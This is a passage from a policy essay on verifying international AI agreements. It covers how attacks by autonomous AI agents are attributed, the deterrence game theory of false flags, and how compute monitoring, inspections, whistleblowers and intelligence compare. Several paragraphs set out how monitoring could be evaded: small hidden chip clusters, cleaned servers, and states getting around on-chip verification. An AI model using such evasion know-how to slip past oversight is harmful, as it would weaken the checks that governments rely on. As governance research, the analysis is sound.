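Before the improvement, Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 percent. An attack that looks Saudi must be Saudi, so Iran retaliates. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76 percent sure that Israel did it, just above the 75 percent it needs to retaliate. After the improvement, an attack that looks Saudi could easily be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity, which makes it a more likely source of attacks that look Israeli. Iran's confidence in those cases falls below 75 percent, so it stops retaliating altogether,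 and both countries attack whenever they can.

The example proves that this can happen, and its numbers put Iran barely above its threshold at the start. Baliga and colleagues also prove that some improvements always strengthen deterrence. These include reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks when the defender always identifies the newly detected attackers correctly. Better detection also helps whenever it doesn't affect how well the defender identifies attackers. Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence when the additional attacks are especially hard to attribute. Attacks that run without human operators, like the exploit_agent case, are a plausible example.

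Stronger evidence can also lead to more attacks. In another example, American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code in an attack makes them certain that North Korea is responsible. But when an attack comes from a North Korean server and doesn't contain the code, they now suspect a false alarm and retaliate less often. North Korea responds by attacking in 33 percent of its opportunities instead of 25 percent. Developer logs could have the same effect on an AI agreement. If governments came to expect matching logs in every genuine case, they might dismiss attacks run on open-weight models, which would give attackers another reason to use those models.

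The paper assumes that attackers know how good the defender's information is, that two attackers never strike at the same moment, and that retaliation benefits the defender if it picks the right target. The last assumption often fails for governments with trade deals to protect, and the model by Edwards and colleagues is more realistic in those cases. But most of the reasoning still applies if the parties treat a formal finding of breach as the retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance, for example through a treaty, to respond more firmly to some signals but sometimes less firmly to ambiguous ones.

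They also find that attackers are more likely to imitate states that are aggressive and easy to identify. The chance of a false attribution should therefore be higher than 5 percent for a state with a bad reputation and recognizable methods.

### Other ways to check an AI agreement

Recent studies of verification mostly concern limits on developing AI, especially on the use of large numbers of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) identifies three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting states that comply demonstrate it. Attribution partly serves to detect violations and may deter them, but it is nearly useless to a state that wants to show it has complied.

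| Method | Timeliness | Coverage | Main source of false alarms | Acceptability to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of operations | After the act, by days or years | Acts that leave traces with a victim or developer | False flags and shared tools | Needs no consent, but the accused distrusts the evidence |
| Compute monitoring | Often before any harm | Large data centers | Ordinary industry that resembles a hidden site | Requires access to sensitive equipment |
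| Inspections | Before harm, if inspectors visit in time | Declared or suspected sites | Permitted work that looks like prohibited work | Intrusive, though neutral inspectors help |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Before or after | Secret orders and projects known to insiders | Grudges, misunderstandings and lies | Governments may treat disclosure as betrayal |
| National intelligence | Before or after | Potentially any activity | Planted or misread information | Needs no consent, but others can't easily check it |

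Compute monitoring has the best chance of catching a dangerous project early, but it works only at a large scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites and other methods can find most unconcealed data centers with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. If a state hides its facilities, the paper can't rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

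An AI-run cyberattack can need far less compute. Roughly assuming that a single server with eight chips processes 20,000 tokens a second, it could read the 1.4 billion tokens of Vapor Panda's largest reported intrusion in under 20 hours. Among the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the lowest hardware threshold for monitoring, at 16 H100s. A state could run the attack on half that many chips. Compute monitoring could limit who trains the most capable models, but it would do little to identify who used one to attack a hospital.

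The monitoring technology is also unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these three until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues think that rules on data center computations can't be verified today but probably could be after five years of serious effort.

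Inspectors could start sooner, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspection is also harder for AI than for missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors under a 1987 treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. AI has no comparable test that detects harmful outcomes before they happen. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about biological weapons, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A data center might likewise serve both ordinary customers and hacking agents. An inspector would have to examine what the chips were computing, which is what companies and militaries least want to reveal.

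Whether an accused state accepts a finding depends partly on who did the inspecting. AMC Insights (2026) found that 95 percent of bilateral treaties in its data had the parties inspect each other, while 47 percent of multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution. It argues that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably follow the bilateral pattern, so each side would be judging evidence gathered by its rival.

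Whistleblowers could reveal who gave an order, which satellite images and developers' logs are unlikely to show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year. It proposes protections such as asylum, and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. But Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A covert hacking unit may be small and carefully vetted, and AI agents could reduce the number of people it needs.

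Intelligence agencies can look for orders, training runs and attacks. The proposed superintelligence agreement would rely heavily on these agencies, but the proposal acknowledges that states may struggle to detect secret efforts, for example inside a rival's military facilities. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that unilateral methods are of limited use for checking computations. Cyberattacks are a partial exception because their effects appear on the victim's own machines.

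### Attribution as one layer

The best argument for attribution is that it can detect what the other methods are worst at detecting, such as a state's misuse of a model that it lawfully obtained and ran on a few ordinary servers. Victims also have reason to investigate whether or not a treaty exists. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends combining technical verification with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

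Finding no breach is stronger evidence that none occurred when several methods are combined. Suppose the observer who starts at 30 percent uses three independent methods, each with a 40 percent chance of detecting a breach and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If all three find nothing, the estimate falls to about 10 percent, compared with 21 percent for attribution alone. In practice, the methods won't be fully independent, because a state that confines an operation to a small team with its own servers evades several at once. An innocent state would also have a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so a single alarm should lead to further checks before anyone concludes that a breach occurred.

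For a cyber red line, a credible attribution could trigger a challenge inspection, in which the accused state must answer a specific suspicion at short notice. Inspectors might ask to interview a named unit or examine a server that the attackers used. A guilty state could clean the server first, so the request would have to follow the attribution within days. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But innocent governments also have secrets, so refusal shouldn't count as proof. If guilty states would refuse 90 percent of the time and innocent ones 50 percent, and a report had already raised the estimated probability of guilt to 77 percent, a refusal would raise it to about 86 percent. Agreeing to the inspection would by itself lower it to about 41 percent.
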